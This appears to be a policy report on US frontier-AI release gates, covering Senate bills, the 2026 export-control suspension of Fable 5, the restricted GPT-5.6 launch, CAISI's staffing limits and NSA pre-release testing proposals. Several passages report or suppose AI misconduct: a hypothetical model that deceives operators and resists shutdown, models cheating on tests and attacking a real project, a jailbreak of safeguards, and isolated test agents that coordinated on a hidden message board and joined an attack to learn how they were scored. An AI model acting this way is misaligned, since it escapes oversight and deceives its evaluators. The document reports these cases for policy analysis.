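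Republican leaders were not persuaded. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI bill had a critical mass of support. John Thune, the majority leader, preferred a bill he was writing with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote on any solution. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the November elections. He said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. S. 2938 would not impose a moratorium, although its testing duty, on one reading, could have a similar effect on releases. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

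### One model under the four plans

| | 2023 framework | April 2024 letter | S. 5616 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gate** | License for the company, perhaps before development | License before release | Notice before release, with a possible veto | Participation in testing before release |
| **Burden** | Developer keeps up safety programs | Developer shows sufficient safeguards | Office finds safeguards insufficient | Nobody has to show safety or danger |
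| **Deadline** | None | None | 90 days for each stage | None for finishing tests |
| **Scope** | General-purpose and high-risk AI, many kinds of harm | Over 10^26 operations, four weapons-related risks | Over 10^26 operations, the same risks plus radiological | Over 10^26 operations, many risks including loss of control |
| **Fate** | No licensing bill in 2023 | Working group passed it over | Lapsed in January 2025 | In committee, without a vote by September 2026 |

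Heron, the hypothetical model from the discussion of *Certified Safe*, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and was unexpectedly good at hacking. Under the 2023 framework, a developer that already had a license and had tested Heron properly could probably release it. Under the April 2024 framework, the developer would have to wait for a decision, and might get a license to sell Heron only to vetted security companies.

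Under S. 5616, the developer could release Heron to everyone as soon as it had submitted its test results, unless the Commerce Secretary had set a waiting period. The office might ban the model about three months later. The office could not issue a restricted license, but the developer could propose a restricted release and count the restrictions among its safeguards. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would tell the developer how good Heron was at hacking and could do nothing more.

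Suppose that Heron is no better at hacking than older models, but it deceives its operators and tries to avoid being shut down. The license in the April 2024 framework would not help, because the evaluation could consider only the four weapons-related risks. The office in S. 5616 would have the same limit, though it might argue that a model that breaks into computers to escape its operators poses a cyber risk. S. 2938 is the only one of the four proposals that would have the government test for this behavior directly, but it gives the government no power to act on the result.

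The April 2024 letter and both bills would let the developer use Heron internally, whatever the regulator decided. The 2023 framework might have prevented this if its license was meant to cover each model before development began, but the framework is only one page long and leaves this unclear.

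## The White House's informal approval of AI releases in 2026

While Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was in committee, the Trump administration started restricting AI releases without a new law. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models three days after launch, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to offer a new model to only about 20 companies at first. Both companies' models were available to the public by July 9. The administration maintains that AI companies don't need its permission to release anything.

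### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

Much of the administration's concern was about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking. The Information reported that Anthropic chose in April to share it with selected partners instead of the public. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that officials were considering an order to vet similar models, which companies would release "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

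Taken literally, this would have been a release gate as strict as the FDA's, but the order that officials drafted in May was much milder. It would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The White House dropped the draft on May 21, and on June 2 President Trump signed a version that allowed up to 30 days and gave the Commerce Secretary a role in the consultations.

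Executive Order 14409 concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This targets the danger more directly than the Senate bills' compute threshold, but developers can't determine on their own whether a model is covered. They have to ask, which they can do while the model is still under development.

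Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, and the two can together choose trusted partners to receive it early and use it to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when those partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long they can have it before the public does, and OpenAI's delay occurred during this later stage. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company couldn't sue under it for being made to wait too long.

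The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI. Officials can't use this section to require a license, but the order doesn't ban licensing. It leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the arrangement as "voluntary in form" but noted how extensive a system it set up for examining models before release.

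### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems. Before the launch, the US government, the British AI Security Institute and others had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

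Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (summarized in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

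Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that evening it disabled the models for all customers, including the American partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems.

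Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic thought Amazon had found almost nothing. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government could check. If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal kept very little from attackers, and the ability would not count as dangerous under Anderljung and colleagues' definition.

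In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also warned that requiring every company to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This was probably only a slight exaggeration, because the AI Security Institute's testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

#### The power that Commerce used

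The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology. It can notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately and privately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security explains that Commerce had often used such letters to stop American companies from selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein believes this was the first time the department had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

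Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. In it, Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals from all countries. Commerce did not explain what military-intelligence use it was worried about. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Using a model over the internet may not be an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having sent it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable only sends requests and receives answers, without ever seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is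 not a release, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that a foreign company might collect a huge number of the model's answers and use them to train a copy, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic itself has often complained about this. But according to the essay, people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the deemed export rule explicitly excludes finished programs.

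Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government's legal case. He thought that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

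On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court. Commerce lifted the order a week later.

Export law also has an exception for software that is already widely distributed. Anthropic had a plausible claim to it, and a company that had published its model's weights would probably have had a stronger claim. If so, the government's power under export law is weakest over published weights, which are the hardest releases to reverse.

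#### How the suspension ended

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had disabled it.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests from people writing and fixing ordinary software. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, so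 it is hard to tell how much the 19 days improved safety.

The government also got promises about later models. According to a DW report that cites Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and address them. Anthropic said publicly that it would give officials early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also assign staff to work with the government's testers and set aside computing power for them. The June 2 order let companies decide whether to offer early access, but Anthropic made these commitments while the government was blocking its best product, or just after.

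### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

After OpenAI had spent about a month showing GPT-5.6 to the government, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model's launch. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

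On June 26 OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman had told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this period. OpenAI's public description, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder, calling the launch customers trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording leaves open whether OpenAI was only notifying the government or officials could reject customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) supports Altman's version, and adds that OpenAI had not expected the government to insist on approving each customer.

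No official cited a law that required OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic refuse a similar request and lose its two best models. OpenAI called the limited launch the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", but publicly argued that the process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

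CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" on July 7. The public launch followed on July 9, 13 days after the limited one.

The government may not have caused all of the 13-day delay, because OpenAI might have spent some of that time testing anyway. OpenAI said it had chosen a phased release partly because tests can't capture every way people might use a model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to have human testers attack the safeguards for two more weeks before the full launch. But the 13 days don't include any time that the earlier month of government previews may have added.

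| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government action** | Order on June 12, three days after launch | Request in June, before launch |
| **Legal basis** | Export control law | None cited |
| **Access during the restriction** | No customers at first, then Mythos 5 for over 100 US organizations | About 20 companies at launch |
| **Public access** | Restored July 1 | Began July 9 |
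| **Public delay** | 19 days | 13 days from the limited launch |
| **What ended it** | New classifier and promises of cooperation | More government testing |

### The unpublished framework

OpenAI described its limited launch as a temporary step while the government worked out a regular process. The June order had given agencies 60 days to design one. The White House finished the framework in August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that it had not been made public. A further voluntary accord followed on September 29. Because it is voluntary, it does not outlaw releasing a model without the government's agreement.

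In October the law and policy site Lawfare published Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The framework was still not public, and it was unclear which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is important to the British AI Security Institute.

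Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn what the government considers hard to defend against. But the June order calls only for the tests to be classified, so officials could still publish the deadlines, the kinds of models covered and the procedure for contesting a decision.

### Licensing without rules

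Critics argue that in June the administration created a licensing system without any of the rules that normally come with one. Transformer wrote soon after the Fable order that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the order a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

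S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, had most of what these critics found missing, including a published threshold, a deadline for reviews and a right of appeal. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic contained no specific details of the security concern. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a published standard to meet or a date by which officials had to decide. Preparing evidence in advance is the easiest way to shorten a review, but a developer in that position can't do it.

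Without rules, it is also hard to tell whether the government is treating companies equally. When Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June, the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. As Axios observed, the restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken the suspicion that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. Some suspicion remains because OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic faced a shutdown after launch, though Anthropic had earlier turned down a request.

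Many of the critics do not oppose licensing itself. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the shutdown, the company repeated that it wanted the government to have this power, under a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein also concluded that Congress would have to provide standards and a procedure if the government intended to decide when models could be available.

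#### The administration's denial

A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

The official's claim is probably legally right about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could have ignored the request without breaking any rule that officials had cited. It is wrong about Fable, because between June 12 and June 30 Anthropic needed an export license to let foreigners use the model, and could not practically serve anyone else without one. The official also said that the June 2 order bars mandatory licensing, but the order only declines to authorize it.

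Commerce imposed a license on Anthropic alone, after release, while OpenAI received only a request. How much a request differs from a license in practice depends on what a company expects to happen if it refuses, and after June 12 every developer had reason to expect an order. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the government have even more reason to comply. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove noted that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at will.

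#### The case for short delays

The obvious reply is that avoiding a serious attack justifies a delay of two or three weeks. Loveless presents a version of this argument as one of two ways to see the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a law firm's commentary. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access immediately and argue about the technical evidence afterward. Anthropic could recover from 19 days of lost sales, but the victims of a major attack might not recover as easily.

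The delays were short by the standards of other regulators. A dispute under S. 5616 could have lasted 280 days, and the FDA's deadline for an ordinary drug application is 10 months. Informality may partly explain this. The government had no regulation to write and no queue of applicants, and senior officials gave their attention to two companies.

This makes the reply more convincing for an emergency than for routine releases. Officials at that level can't spend weeks on every model, and CAISI has limited staff. No rule would stop the next delay from lasting three months. The harm from restricting a model also depends on who loses access. The June restrictions kept powerful models from people trying to fix vulnerabilities as well as people trying to exploit them, and attackers could still use other models that were nearly as good.

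Future delays may also be harder to measure. Anthropic launched Fable before the government objected, so the public could see how long it was unavailable. Now that Anthropic has promised officials early access, disagreements are more likely to happen before a launch date is public, so a model might be released a month late without anyone outside the company and the government knowing.

### Did training slow down?

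Neither restriction stopped anyone from training a model. The June 2 order lets a developer ask about a model that is still in training, but it doesn't require approval before training starts. Both companies could work on their next models while they waited, so the June delays affected release dates much more than the pace of development.

The export order came closest to restricting development because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. If such controls lasted, they would also make it difficult for American AI companies to hire from abroad. The government has a stronger legal case for restricting employees who work directly with the weights than for restricting ordinary users, because those employees have access to the underlying technology.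 A permanent order could slow research more than a short wait before each release would. This order lasted 18 days, and nobody has published an estimate of how much work Anthropic lost because of it.

Both companies also diverted some effort from other projects. Anthropic had to train its new classifier and promised the government a "significant" amount of computing power, without giving a figure. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington. This effort was probably small compared with what the companies already put into safety testing. OpenAI, for example, had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, an older type of AI processor, to run automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards.

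Anthropic's later releases show no obvious slowdown. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 followed at intervals of two to three months. They might have come slightly sooner without the events of June, and some may have needed much less training than an entirely new model.

At that speed, even short reviews would matter if a company had to wait for one before starting its next model. If Anthropic took 80 days to build each version and could do nothing useful while it waited, a 19-day wait would reduce its pace by about a fifth, and the 90 days in the May draft would reduce it by more than half. But the May draft applied only before release, so its 90 days would have delayed each model without making releases less frequent.

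## The US government's AI testing center and the limits of its staff

A public body would have to review applications for a federal license, and the most likely candidate is the Commerce Department center that tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June. The administration has since renamed the center, formerly CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has roughly 30 staff. If American companies had to wait for its approval, they could release only as many frontier models as those staff could review.

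### A small center without a permanent director

The Biden administration set up the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the Trump administration was firing federal employees who were still on probation. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) noted that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. The center survived, and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to focus on national security and foreign AI.

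In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over temporarily. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

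The White House has become more involved in the center's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three senior officials to report to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the center more influence and money. Critics fear the White House will soften the center's findings to please AI companies.

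In June the administration also stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). NIST has since listed assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the ban was not complete. The missing reports seem to be mainly on American models, the ones a license would cover.

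#### The British comparison

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026. The Washington think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million, because it also has a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British AI Security Institute gets about eight times the $10 million, according to ABC News, or almost six times the $15 million, according to Transformer. These comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 to $90 million a year.

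The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute has about 100 employees. The figure of roughly 30 for the American staff comes from Transformer, which reports that the British staff is more than three times as large. IFP's cost estimate implies a similar number, since $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 technical employees at about $350,000 each per year, including overhead.

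The British institute also has more public results. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. The reports may understate CAISI's work, because its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. Neither body has the legal power to block a model.

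### How much work a review takes

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024 (MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*), so it has completed about 24 evaluations a year since then. If 30 people had worked only on evaluations for 220 days a year, each evaluation would have taken about 275 person-days. The true average is probably lower, because the staff also write technical guidelines, study foreign models and represent the United States abroad.

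Skilled testers can find a serious problem quickly. The New York Times reports that the British institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute also published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it may have had access earlier.

A licensing review would take longer. As IFP explains, evaluators have to experiment with the tools and instructions around a model to discover its full abilities. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning, partly to check whether faulty questions caused any of its failures. A licensing body would also have to explain a refusal well enough to defend it in court. Published figures don't show how many person-days this would take, so any estimate of the center's capacity has to assume a number.

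### How staffing limits approvals

Suppose the center has 30 evaluators who each work 220 days a year, or 6,600 person-days in total. If a review takes 600 person-days (ten people for twelve weeks, for example), the center can finish 11 a year. If developers submit 15 applications a year, the backlog grows by 4 a year and reaches 8 after two years. A new applicant would then wait almost nine months for its review to begin.

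Some of these inputs can be made more realistic. The center has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If all five released a new version every two to three months, as Anthropic has recently, and every version needed a license, the center would receive 20 to 30 applications a year. But reviews might take no longer than today's evaluations.

| Applications a year | Person-days per review | Reviews finished a year | Backlog after two years | Wait before review |
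|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 600 | 11 | 8 | almost 9 months |
| 25 | 600 | 11 | 28 | about 2½ years |
| 25 | 275 | 24 | 2 | 1 month |
| 15 | 275 | 24 | none | little or none |

The depth of each review therefore matters at least as much as the number of applications. At its present pace, the center could nearly keep up with 25 applications a year, but not if each review took twice as much work.

Assuming 30 full-time evaluators is generous. IFP expects a testing center to have one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, so about 26 of 30 staff would be technical. If half of those 26 kept doing the center's other work, the remaining 13 would finish fewer than five reviews a year, at 600 days of staff time per review. A law that required separate reviews before training and before release would also halve the number of models the center could approve.

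A model would be obsolete after a wait of two and a half years, so developers would skip minor versions and apply only for their most important models. This would keep the backlog from growing indefinitely. In the long run, the cap of 11 approvals a year, or about two for each of the five developers, would matter more than the queue. Developers could still train and use other models internally under a release gate. A training gate would limit the number of large training runs, though companies might respond by making each run bigger.

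Even a center with enough staff for an average year would sometimes have a queue of models to test, because launches bunch together. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for example, came out within three weeks of each other.

### When the center misses its deadline

A shortage of staff slows AI only if the law makes developers wait. Suppose the law sets a deadline for each review, developers submit 15 models a year, and a full review takes 600 person-days. Once a backlog has formed, the results for a typical year would be:

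| Evaluators | If a late decision means the model must wait | If a late decision means the model may proceed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 or 6 models released, all reviewed | 15 released, 9 or 10 without a full review |
| 30 | 11 released, all reviewed | 15 released, 4 without a full review |
| 45 | 15 released, all reviewed | 15 released, all reviewed |

Cutting the center's staff from 30 evaluators to 15 halves the number of releases if models not reviewed in time are blocked by default. If they are allowed by default, the number of releases stays the same, but more than twice as many models go unreviewed. With 45 evaluators, the center can review every model in time, so the default hardly matters.

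The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this problem in a proposed framework that would require the center to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if the center missed its deadline, so the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The center couldn't block a model even if it finished on time, so a staff shortage would mainly leave the government with less information.

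The default also affects whether developers want the center to grow. A developer that must wait for a decision has a strong reason to lobby for more reviewers. If a late decision counts as approval, the developer benefits when the center's budget is small. It can even benefit from answering the center's questions slowly, unless the law pauses the deadline while the center waits for answers. OpenAI has already asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News.

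Congress could set different defaults for different models. After a brief screening, a minor update might go ahead at the deadline, while a model with new hacking abilities would have to wait. This would leave the center more time for the riskiest models, but the screening would also need staff, and a screening mistake could let a dangerous model through.

### Understaffing as a deliberate brake

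Some supporters of slowing AI might prefer to keep the center small. If the law made developers wait for approval, Congress could hold the industry to about 11 approved models a year without voting for a limit, just by leaving the center's budget alone. This could work for a while, but a later Congress could undo it cheaply. To finish four more reviews a year, the center would need 2,400 more person-days, or 11 more evaluators, at a cost of under $4 million a year by IFP's estimate.

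A queue also delays safe models as much as dangerous ones. Even an update that made a model harder to misuse would have to wait if it needed approval.

Someone would have to decide the order in which to review applications. Reviewing them in order of arrival would encourage companies to file before they were ready. Letting officials choose would give them a favor to hand out, since a place at the front of the queue could save a company nine months. Transformer describes the recent decision to block Mythos and Fable as the result of a "war of influence" among officials, the president's advisers and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results had little effect.

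Companies waiting in the queue would also press the center to approve models faster, and the easiest way to do that would be to do less work on each one. If the center cut each review from 600 person-days to 440, the same 30 people could handle all 15 applications. The queue would stop growing, and outsiders might never learn that the reviews had become less thorough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces a similar temptation now that it has shorter deadlines and fewer staff.

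The most serious harm may be to public trust. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that weakened agencies and the influence of outside interests already undermine confidence in federal AI oversight. A long queue for review would weaken that confidence further, particularly if the center still couldn't publish its reports on American models. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a model was late because it was dangerous or because no one had started reviewing it. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* warns that each improvised intervention can make the next one more arbitrary.

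A cap or waiting period written into the law could slow releases as much as a shortage of reviewers would, and the center would still have enough people to find out which models are dangerous.

### Ways to add capacity

#### More money and better pay

The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $27 million for the center. IFP thinks that about $26 million would pay for a limited version that runs basic tests, and that the center would need $84 million to carry out everything in the administration's AI plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A House bill would authorize only $20 million because of a procedural limit, Transformer reports.

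Even $84 million would not guarantee quick licensing. IFP assigns $13.7 million of it to monitoring AI and running evaluations, enough for about 39 people at its usual cost per person. If they did nothing else, they could finish about 14 reviews a year, at 600 person-days each. The center could do many more if it moved staff from building tests to reviews, which IFP suggests it could do once the first set of tests is ready.

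Higher pay would help the American center, but it doesn't explain Britain's advantage. Apart from senior leaders, employees of the British institute earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. IFP assumes almost the same salary in its estimate for technical staff at the American center. That is the top of the ordinary federal scale, but it is probably less attractive in San Francisco, where the center has an office and competes with AI companies for staff. IFP recommends paying senior researchers more, and the 2024 Senate bill S. 5616 would have let its review office hire up to 50 people outside the usual pay rules.

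Factors other than pay also make hiring harder. The center hires only US citizens and requires them to work in person, according to NIST. An American leads the British institute's team for attacking models, but CAISI could not hire a British citizen for the same job. Researchers may also hesitate to join an office whose last two directors left, one after four days and the other after three months.

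#### Fees from developers

At IFP's rate, a review of 600 person-days would cost a little under $1 million. A developer could easily afford a fee of that size, since training a frontier model costs far more. Fee revenue could rise and fall with the number of applications, so the center would not have to wait for Congress to approve more funding whenever the industry grew. Drug companies already fund FDA reviewers through fees, though this risks making the agency dependent on them.

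Even with money from fees, the center would need time to recruit and train evaluators, and many people with the right skills already work for the companies whose models the center would review.

#### Outside evaluators

The government could accredit outside organizations to do much of the testing. AI companies already hire outside testers, but a tester that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors, assign them to developers instead of letting developers choose, and fund them through voluntary fees from companies. A licensing law would probably have to make the fees compulsory, because companies could otherwise stop paying after an unfavorable audit.

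The government could also use research centers that already work for it, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends them for the assessments under the June order because they have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal acknowledges that an additional assessor takes time and money, so outside help could let the government handle more reviews but make each one take longer.

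The gain from using outside evaluators depends on how much of their work the center has to repeat. If they ran the tests and the center spent 150 person-days checking each case, its own 30 evaluators could decide 44 cases a year instead of 11. But the less the center checked, the more the license would depend on the outside evaluators' judgment.

Building this capacity would also take time. The center announced a partnership with the testing company Scale AI in February 2025, and Scale published the partnership's first test 20 months later, in October 2026. The test has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes, and Scale has tried it on about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale expects the government to interpret the results and make the policy decisions. Scale also builds tests for private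 companies, so a licensing law would need rules about evaluators that work for applicants.

With so few frontier developers today, enlarging the center may be simpler than relying on private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a government-run assessment of roughly five developers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Private assessors would become more useful if dozens of companies needed licenses.

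#### AI-assisted evaluation

Evaluators already automate some of their work. The British testers who got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts. The British institute, UK AISI, has released a tool that saves computing power by ending a test once the results are precise enough. AI models could also read the long records of a model's reasoning and flag passages for a person to check.

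A regulator could not leave the whole review to AI models, though. The reviewing model might miss the same dangers as the model under review, especially if the same company made both. People would also have to supervise the tests, since models cheat on them and Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one.

AI would also speed up the developers' work. If AI cut a review to 300 person-days, the center could finish 22 reviews a year. But if it also helped developers submit 30 models a year instead of 15, then after two years a new applicant would still face a wait of almost nine months.

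## Bills in Congress in 2026 for mandatory testing and blocking of models

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The next month METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluators scored the test. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a release from Representative Lori Trahan's office that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", apparently referring to the break-in.

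Houchin was sponsoring one of several 2026 proposals that would require developers to show their models to the government, let officials block dangerous ones, or both. Under the proposals whose terms are known, a company could release a model unless an official blocked it.

### Three weeks with the National Security Agency

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The president's June order allows up to 30 days of early access, but companies can decline.

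The NSA would test the model and offer the company "voluntary security guidance" on fixing its weaknesses. Companies that run power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could also try the model against their own systems in a secure NSA facility. After 21 days the company could release the model without anyone's approval, whatever the tests had found, so neither the company nor the government would have to prove anything. The benefit would come from giving defenders time to prepare before the release.

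Under the bill's penalty clause, a company that failed to give the NSA access on time would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the NSA's guidance. The bill sets no deadline for the NSA to write that guidance, so for such a company it would work much like a license. The company could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within 7 days of a warning from the Attorney General. A company that gave access on time would not have broken the rule, so it shouldn't need the guidance.

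Warner's bill covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. A new board at NIST would develop tests to decide which abilities count. With no compute threshold, the bill would catch dangerous models that were cheap to train, but it could also cover a very large number of models, since people can modify most models with published weights. Developers would have to enter covered models in a public registry before release, but could contest the requirement.

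As with a release gate, the 21-day wait would delay each model without making releases less frequent. Some of the wait would overlap with the company's own final tests. The bill doesn't specify whether a change to the model restarts the 21 days. If a change did restart them, a company that found a fault on day 20 would have a reason to leave it in.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would give a safety board 45 days' access to models. That is more than half the time between releases for a company that releases a new version every 80 days. If the board could examine models but not block them, the wait would end on day 45 however few staff it had. The bill's supporters tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can stop by objecting. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected on September 29, the same day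 as the White House's voluntary accord, so the bill's failure does not show how many senators supported it.

### The Senate leaders' draft

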